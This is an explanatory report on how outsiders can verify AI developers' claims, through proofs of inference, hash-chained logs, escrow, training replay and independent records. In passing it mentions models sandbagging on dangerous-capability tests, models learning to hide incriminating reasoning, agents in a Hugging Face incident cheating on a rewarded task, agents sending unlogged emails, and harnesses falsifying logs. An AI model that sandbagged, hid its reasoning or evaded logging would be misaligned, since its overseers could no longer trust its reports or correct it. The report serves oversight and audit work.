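Some huge calculations can be checked without being repeated. An old method does this for the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers), which makes up most of a language model's computation. Suppose someone multiplies two tables, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the result is *C*. Repeating the work in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a column of 1,000 random numbers, *r*, and test whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes three million.

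The two results are equal if *C* is right, and almost always differ if even one number in it is wrong. When the checker picks from about two billion possible numbers and does arithmetic that wraps round at that size, a wrong *C* passes at most about once in two billion tries. Modern proof systems apply related random checks to numbers that the checker never sees. The developer commits to those numbers before it knows which checks it will face, so it can't adjust them to pass. Random masking hides whatever the checks would otherwise reveal.

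### What a proof costs in 2026

The time needed to prove a language model's output has fallen quickly. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's summary of a talk, puts it at 1.5 seconds for one token from GPT-2, down from 3,600 three years earlier. But GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than running the model. In March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) described proofs as taking hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

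Anthropic released its FlashProve system in November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare helped build it. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, rather than on Anthropic's Claude.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the first step, committing to the model, takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one H100 chip proves about 110 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests together. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Producing the proofs took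 about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

An auditor needs proofs for only a sample of replies, which matters because no company would do that much extra computing for all of them. If a developer had to prove its replies to one request in 1,000, chosen at random by an outsider after the model had answered, the proofs would add about 7% to its normal chip time. By the rule of three, about 300 such proofs would give a 95% chance of catching a developer that secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests.

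FlashProve does not yet prove everything such an auditor would want. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) lists several specific gaps, though he is describing a competing system. By default, a proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choices that models normally make among likely words, and it does not detect when someone has cut a reply short. The text can't exceed 1,024 tokens, far too few for the record of an AI agent at work.

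Song raises a more basic objection. FlashProve computes in whole numbers, whereas companies run their models with rounded decimals, so the proof covers only a close copy of the model. The copy's highest-ranked token differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If such differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match exactly only about once in 1,100 times, even at the lower rate. An honest company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers or accept a standard loose enough to allow the differences.

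Sable, Solberg's system, proves a complete reply, including the random choices, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But it lacks the masking that makes a proof zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them all, and he therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Sable also runs a whole-number version of the model, whose highest-ranked token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions.

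Song's own design checks random samples of the calculation, allowing for rounding, without changing the company's normal arithmetic. If half of the work is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is one in 2¹⁰⁵. But with the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples, and lowering the share that could be skipped to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times the computing resources.

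Bugs are another worry. The FlashProve team proved the main properties of its protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. A person has to compare them, and readers who can't do so still have to trust experts. However, anyone with the skill can examine the code, which is not true of the evidence behind METR's redacted assessment.

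Some researchers would rather not wait for zero-knowledge proofs to mature. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that inspectors rerun random samples of recorded work on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B".

### Proofs about training data

A developer could in principle use the same mathematics to commit to its training dataset and then prove a statement about it, such as "no document in this set is on the following list of dangerous texts". This is fairly easy for exact copies. The developer computes the hash of every document, sorts the hashes, and commits to the sorted list. To show that a text is not in the set, it reveals the two neighbouring hashes that the text's hash would fall between. The outsider sees two meaningless strings of characters and none of the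 documents.

Changing one comma gives a text a completely different hash, so this method finds only exact copies. To catch near copies, the developer would have to prove that it ran a more flexible search, perhaps with a language model, over the whole dataset. At present prices, that would be prohibitively expensive for trillions of tokens, since one chip processing 110 tokens a second would need almost 300 years to get through one trillion.

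The developer would also have to prove that it trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. This is much harder than proving a single answer, because training repeats a similar calculation an enormous number of times and changes the weights each time. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and others needed about 15 minutes to prove one step in the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes proofs of training for large language models, but nobody has shown that such a proof is affordable for a model as large as those the leading companies sell. A developer that says it cannot prove what its best model learned from is, for now, probably right. It could still let an outsider's search run on the data in an enclave. (Training records offer a cheaper partial check, which the next section covers.)

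### What a correct answer leaves open

A valid attestation or proof can support only a narrow statement. According to Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, attestation certifies that an approved program processed a particular input and that nobody changed the output, but it "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

Neither method alone shows that the tested model is the one customers use. In the Gemini pilot, Google supplied the weights. The enclave could confirm which weights it had loaded, but AVERI had no independent fingerprint of the model behind Google's public service to compare them with. A dishonest developer could submit a safer model for testing than the one it sells. An evaluator can make this harder by asking both the tested model and the public service some questions that need not stay secret and comparing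 the answers, though filters on the public service may also cause differences.

Proofs could close this gap if the evaluator tested weights the developer had committed to, and customers received occasional proofs that their replies came from the weights in that same commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as technically feasible with current methods. It also describes this as commercially useful, because developers want to know whether an intruder has tampered with their models. The proofs would cover only the weights, so the developer could still change its filters, or the hidden instructions it gives the model, without changing the commitment.

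The gap is larger for AI agents. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove a single run of the model but not the rest of the process, including the tools an agent uses. A provider could invent a web search result, feed it to the model and still prove that the model responded to it as stated. In an accident like the one at Hugging Face, much of what matters happens in the agent's tools.

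An evaluator may also ask the wrong question. A benchmark of harmful requests, for example, does not measure whether a model would sabotage its developer's research. A model may also have learned to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, in which case the enclave will accurately report a misleadingly low score. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests robust against models trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem. They suggest that hardware might confirm that nobody had trained a model this way, but doing so while keeping the training private is also very hard. The most private form of the test is also the easiest to fool, because an evaluator who sees only a total score is less likely to notice something odd than one who reads the answers.

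### When does an enclave defeat "we cannot let anyone test this"?

A developer that refuses to allow any test usually argues that its weights must stay secret. That argument fails if the evaluator wants only a score and the developer hosts the machine. The weights stay on the developer's premises, the score carries about ten bits of information, and attacks on enclaves need physical access that the evaluator does not have. The developer could protect its weights equally well by running the test on its ordinary computers. The enclave protects the evaluator, by keeping its questions private and providing some evidence of what ran. A developer therefore can't object that it would have to see the questions first, or that outsiders would have to take its word for the result.

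A developer can fairly object that its model is too big for an enclave. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many connected machines, and Trask and colleagues describe tests on such systems as the next step. This is a good reason not to use an enclave for now, but the developer could still run a test on its own machines. Cost is a weaker objection, because the computing is cheap and a second test with the same partner could reuse much of the legal and technical work from the first.

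A developer has a better case for refusing when the evaluator wants written answers from an unreleased model, or wants to host the weights elsewhere. An enclave, like a remote search of patient records, is a poor substitute for reading the material directly when investigators do not yet know what they are looking for. Nobody would have thought to count the agents that noticed the Hugging Face attack and stayed out of it before reading the reasoning of one such agent.

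An enclave suits narrower questions, such as whether any agent tried to reach the internet before the date when a company's published account of an accident begins. The asker and the developer could agree on a search, run it on the log inside an enclave and release only a yes or a no. The asker would then not have to take the developer's word that the search had run as agreed. A "no" would still be weak evidence if someone had removed the earlier entries before the log went in.

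## How can a reviewer know that the artifact is complete and genuine?

A developer can leave records out of a log, alter them, or delete the whole log before anyone asks to see it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, it admitted that on many points it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith. It added that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

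METR had Anthropic confirm a list of assumptions, then tried to check the company's answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR approach other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next, although these figures mattered to its conclusions.

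An honest answer can also be wrong. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The limits were similar in METR's 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR says "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the four assurance levels, think that only an audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception, and that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. But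 less demanding checks can make particular kinds of deception harder.

### Fingerprints published in advance

A hash commitment shows whether a file has changed since a certain date. The developer computes the file's hash when it creates the file, publishes the hash and keeps the file secret. A reviewer who later sees the file computes its hash again and compares it with the published one. The hashes match only if the file is unchanged, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

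The hash of a long document reveals almost nothing about the document, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse to publish the hash. Very short files are an exception. Someone who suspects that a file contains only "yes" or "no" can hash both words and see which matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

Anthropic already uses hash commitments for flaws that its models find in other people's software. It can't describe a flaw publicly until the maintainers have had time to repair it. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company published commitments to undisclosed flaws in April 2026. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) public ledger contained 7,349 hashes. When the company withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the page with a note. Keeping withdrawn hashes visible is a good rule,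 because a developer could otherwise commit to several versions of a file and later reveal whichever it preferred.

The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider can rely only on the date when somebody else saved a copy of the page. The ledger also covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, while its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. That is reasonable for the ledger's purpose, but if nobody published a hash of a file, the file can be removed without outsiders being able to tell.

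### Chained logs

A log grows all the time, so a developer needs a way to commit to each new entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, uses a common design called a hash chain:

1. Each entry gets a number, one higher than the last.
2. The entry also stores the hash of the entry before it.
3. The system hashes the number, the previous hash and the new content together, and stores the result as the entry's own hash.

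Suppose someone deletes entry 3 from a log of 10,000 entries. Entry 4 still contains the hash of entry 3, which does not match the hash of entry 2, and the entry numbers jump from 2 to 4. To hide the deletion, they have to renumber the 9,997 later entries and recompute all their hashes. A computer can do this almost instantly, so a chain that only the developer holds offers little protection against the developer. But the recomputed log ends in a different hash, so any outsider who kept the original final hash can detect the deletion.

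Removing the end of a log is even easier. If someone cuts the last 500 entries from a log of 10,000, the remaining 9,500 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety system for agents that design genomes, points out that a verifier therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

The developer can still rewrite any log entries it has added since it last gave an outsider a hash, so it should deposit hashes often. If OpenAI had deposited one every day during the Hugging Face incident, it would have committed to most of the log before discovering that its own models were responsible.

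A chain can also accommodate users' right to have their conversations deleted. In aiAuthZ's design, the hashes cover a fingerprint of the content rather than the stored text, so the operator can erase the text without breaking the chain. The chain also records the erasure, so a developer could delete a conversation and still show a reviewer when it did so.

Few agent systems in early 2026 protected their records against undetected changes. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed did.

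### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain protects an entry only after a program has written it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a chained log for AI agents, states that it does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an invented company whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is chained and signed, and every hash is correct. The log lists three emails with attachments sent to outside addresses, but the company's mail gateway, which every such email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, somebody may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

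Zhao also proves that checking the agent's own log cannot settle such a question, however thorough the check. The agent could write exactly the same log in two different cases, one where it sent only the three emails, all with permission, and another where it also sent a fourth without permission and did not record it. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so a verdict of "no violations" would be wrong in the second. To rule out a violation, the auditor needs a record that neither the agent nor the team running it controls. Proving a violation is easier, because evidence of a single unauthorised email is enough.

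An agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, normally also writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one working harness falsify its log as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others, but the hash chain passed verification in all 28. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

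Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lost some of the model's attempted actions in 19 of 28 ordinary runs because it rejected certain replies without recording the reply or the rejection. Careful reading does little to catch such gaps. When the researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs, the AI reader that best balanced detections against false alarms flagged 49% of the altered copies. Three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37%.

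A second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own log of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and of every program the agent started, then checked this log and the harness's log against each other. In the strictest test, with all the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered logs. The model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in those runs matched the second log exactly.

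This evidence comes from short programming tasks, and records of an AI developer's internal tests are harder to check. When a company tests its own model, it may run the harness, the model and the second log, so none of them is independent. An outside reviewer working inside the company could keep the second log. Otherwise, independent records exist mainly where the agent interacted with somebody else's computers, as it did at Hugging Face.

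### A copy outside the developer's control

A reviewer can use hashes to detect that a file is missing, but not to recover it. In 2022, a year before anyone sued it over copyright, OpenAI deleted two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, which contained data from the pirate library LibGen. Legal Reader quotes Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's remark that these are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has ever deleted, and that it gave "non-use" as the reason. When authors later asked for more detail about why, OpenAI claimed attorney-client privilege.

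In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). The district judge reversed that order in February 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge*, 2026). OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for the deletion, but that is very hard for an outsider to check when the data is deleted and the messages are privileged.

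Escrow, which businesses have long used for software, would have kept a copy. A supplier deposits its source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. Codekeeper, which sells this service, now offers it for AI systems and lists model weights and training data among the things a contract may need to cover. It advertises daily deposits into encrypted storage that nobody can overwrite, with a monthly check (Codekeeper).

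That service protects customers who depend on a product. There seems to be no public example of a leading AI developer putting weights, training data or logs in escrow for safety reviewers. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years anything they redact, but they hold it themselves. Setting up an escrow for safety reviewers would therefore mean settling several questions that have not come up in commercial contracts.

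One question is who should hold the deposit. A commercial escrow agent knows how to write the contract but may not be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service. A regulator may have better security, but a developer could reasonably worry about what a government would do with its model. The deposit is safer if the holder has only an encrypted copy and no single party has the key.

Cryptographers can split a key among five people so that any three can recover it but any two learn nothing about it. In a simpler case, any two of three people can recover the key. Suppose the key is the number 42. Someone picks a random slope, say 7, draws the line *y* = 42 + 7*x*, and gives the three people the points (1, 49), (2, 56) and (3, 63). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 42. One person alone can't, because lines through a single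 point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. They use a curve instead of a line when recovering the key requires more than two people.

The five shares could go to the developer, the escrow agent, a regulator, a court-appointed expert and an outside reviewer. The developer could then not open the deposit alone or stop the others from opening it. Developers would probably ask for a veto, but that would leave them with roughly the same power to refuse as they have now. The contract would have to name the events that trigger release, such as a court order, a serious accident, or a file that does not match its published hash.

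A second copy also gives thieves a second target, and encryption protects it only until somebody decrypts it for use. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, notes that reviewers would have to decrypt the weights to run their checks. They should do this on a guarded machine with no way to send files out. Because encrypted nonsense looks the same as encrypted weights, they would also need to open a deposit occasionally, without warning, to check what it contains.

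For weights, it may be enough to publish a hash and require the developer to keep the file, because a copy in escrow could be stolen and the damage would be great. Logs from internal tests are better suited to escrow because they should contain few or no customer messages, a developer might be tempted to delete them after an accident, and a thief could not run them as a model.

### Replaying parts of the training

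A reviewer may have a genuine dataset and genuine weights and still not know whether the developer used that dataset to produce those weights. Proving this cryptographically takes far too much computation for large models, but a partial check is possible because developers regularly save checkpoints, or copies of the weights, during training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that a verifier start from one checkpoint, train on the data that supposedly came next, and see whether the result matches the following checkpoint. The verifier would do this only for selected segments, since repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

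A dishonest developer might choose convenient starting weights or invent data that lead to the right final weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how to prevent this by deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one document changes both unpredictably, so the developer can't plan a fake training run in advance.

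They also found a cheap way to spot suspicious segments. A model usually predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For each sampled text, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on this text,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that text. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the data. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computing cost of training. In experiments on GPT-2, the researchers' methods exposed a record spliced together from two training runs, and another with made-up checkpoints.

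The check is weakest in the cases that matter most to a safety reviewer. It can miss a modest amount of undisclosed data added in a few segments, because the verifier can't test for texts it doesn't know about. If a run has 1,000 segments and the developer hid something in one of them, replaying 60 at random has only a 6% chance of finding it. Setting the data order in advance, which is part of the method, also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist yet. The rewarded cheating that OpenAI found after the Hugging Face incident came from an agent practising a task, so this method could not have confirmed that finding.

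Honest replays do not always match either. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that hardware differences cause tiny discrepancies, which can build up over a long run. The verifier therefore has to accept near matches, and a careful cheat could try to stay within the tolerance. *OPEN-1B* (2026) avoids this by fixing the order of every calculation, so that an auditor can reproduce the training of a small model exactly. It also records a hash at every step, which slowed training by about 5% on one machine and by 22% on six. The largest developers use thousands of machines, so exact replay of their models may be very expensive.

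*ReplayAudit* (2026) applied replay to a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, but only to a short round of additional training. The developer sealed its records before ten steps were picked at random for checking, so it could not prepare those specific steps. Seven steps matched, and the audit stopped at the eighth.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of small systems trained by reinforcement learning, says that even intact hashes and an exact replay do not establish that the claimed training procedure produced the record. The verifier also has to see the data and the weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest rerunning the work in a data centre that all parties trust, which they call "a tall order". They think most of the methods they review need years of development. However, they mainly had rival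 governments in mind. A reviewer checking a company could perhaps accept the company's own data centre with an observer present.

### Sixty records the developer did not choose

Financial auditors often look for missing entries by starting outside the accounts. They get confirmation of a payment from a third party, then check that the company recorded it. A reviewer can likewise check an AI developer's logs against conversations that users have saved or records held by the victims of an accident. A second set of figures also revealed that users were missing from Facebook's research data.

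Suppose 5% of a developer's records are missing at random, and a reviewer has copies of 60 records from independent sources. As with 60 randomly chosen redactions, the reviewer has about a 95% chance of discovering the gap, almost regardless of the log's size. This check can detect a failed backup or a faulty recording program with little effort.

Checking that the reviewer's 60 customer conversations appear in the developer's records is a poor way to detect a cover-up, because a developer that deletes records on purpose does not choose them at random. If it removes 50 embarrassing conversations out of 10 million, the chance that any of the reviewer's 60 is among them is about 0.03%. If it deletes only records that no outsider has, such as internal tests, the check cannot detect the deletion, even when 5% of the records are missing.

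The reviewer can make deliberate omission riskier by having the developer commit to a hash of the complete log before the reviewer reveals which records it will look for. The reviewer can also plant records by using ordinary accounts to hold conversations of a kind that the developer might want to hide. If the reviewer plants 60 that the developer can't tell from real ones, removing 5% of all such conversations again gives the developer a 95% chance of being caught. Planting works for a public chatbot but not for internal tests, unless a reviewer inside the company can run some of those tests.

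Computing bills can reveal activity that left no other record. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre lists what its chips did and a verifier checks whether enough unexplained time remains for a forbidden project. Suppose a developer's bills show 100 million hours of H100 chip time, and its records account for 92 million. At 40% of the chip's top speed, the other 8 million hours would allow about 10²⁵ operations, roughly the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. This method would not detect the deleted log of one short test, because the test would use too little computing power.

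For a short internal test, the best independent source may be the people who ran it. A reviewer should pick some interviewees from a staff list, since volunteers may differ from their colleagues, and should ask them which tests took place before showing them the company's account. If nobody outside the company saw the test and the staff can't remember it, the reviewer has little to rely on except the company's attestation that the log is complete.
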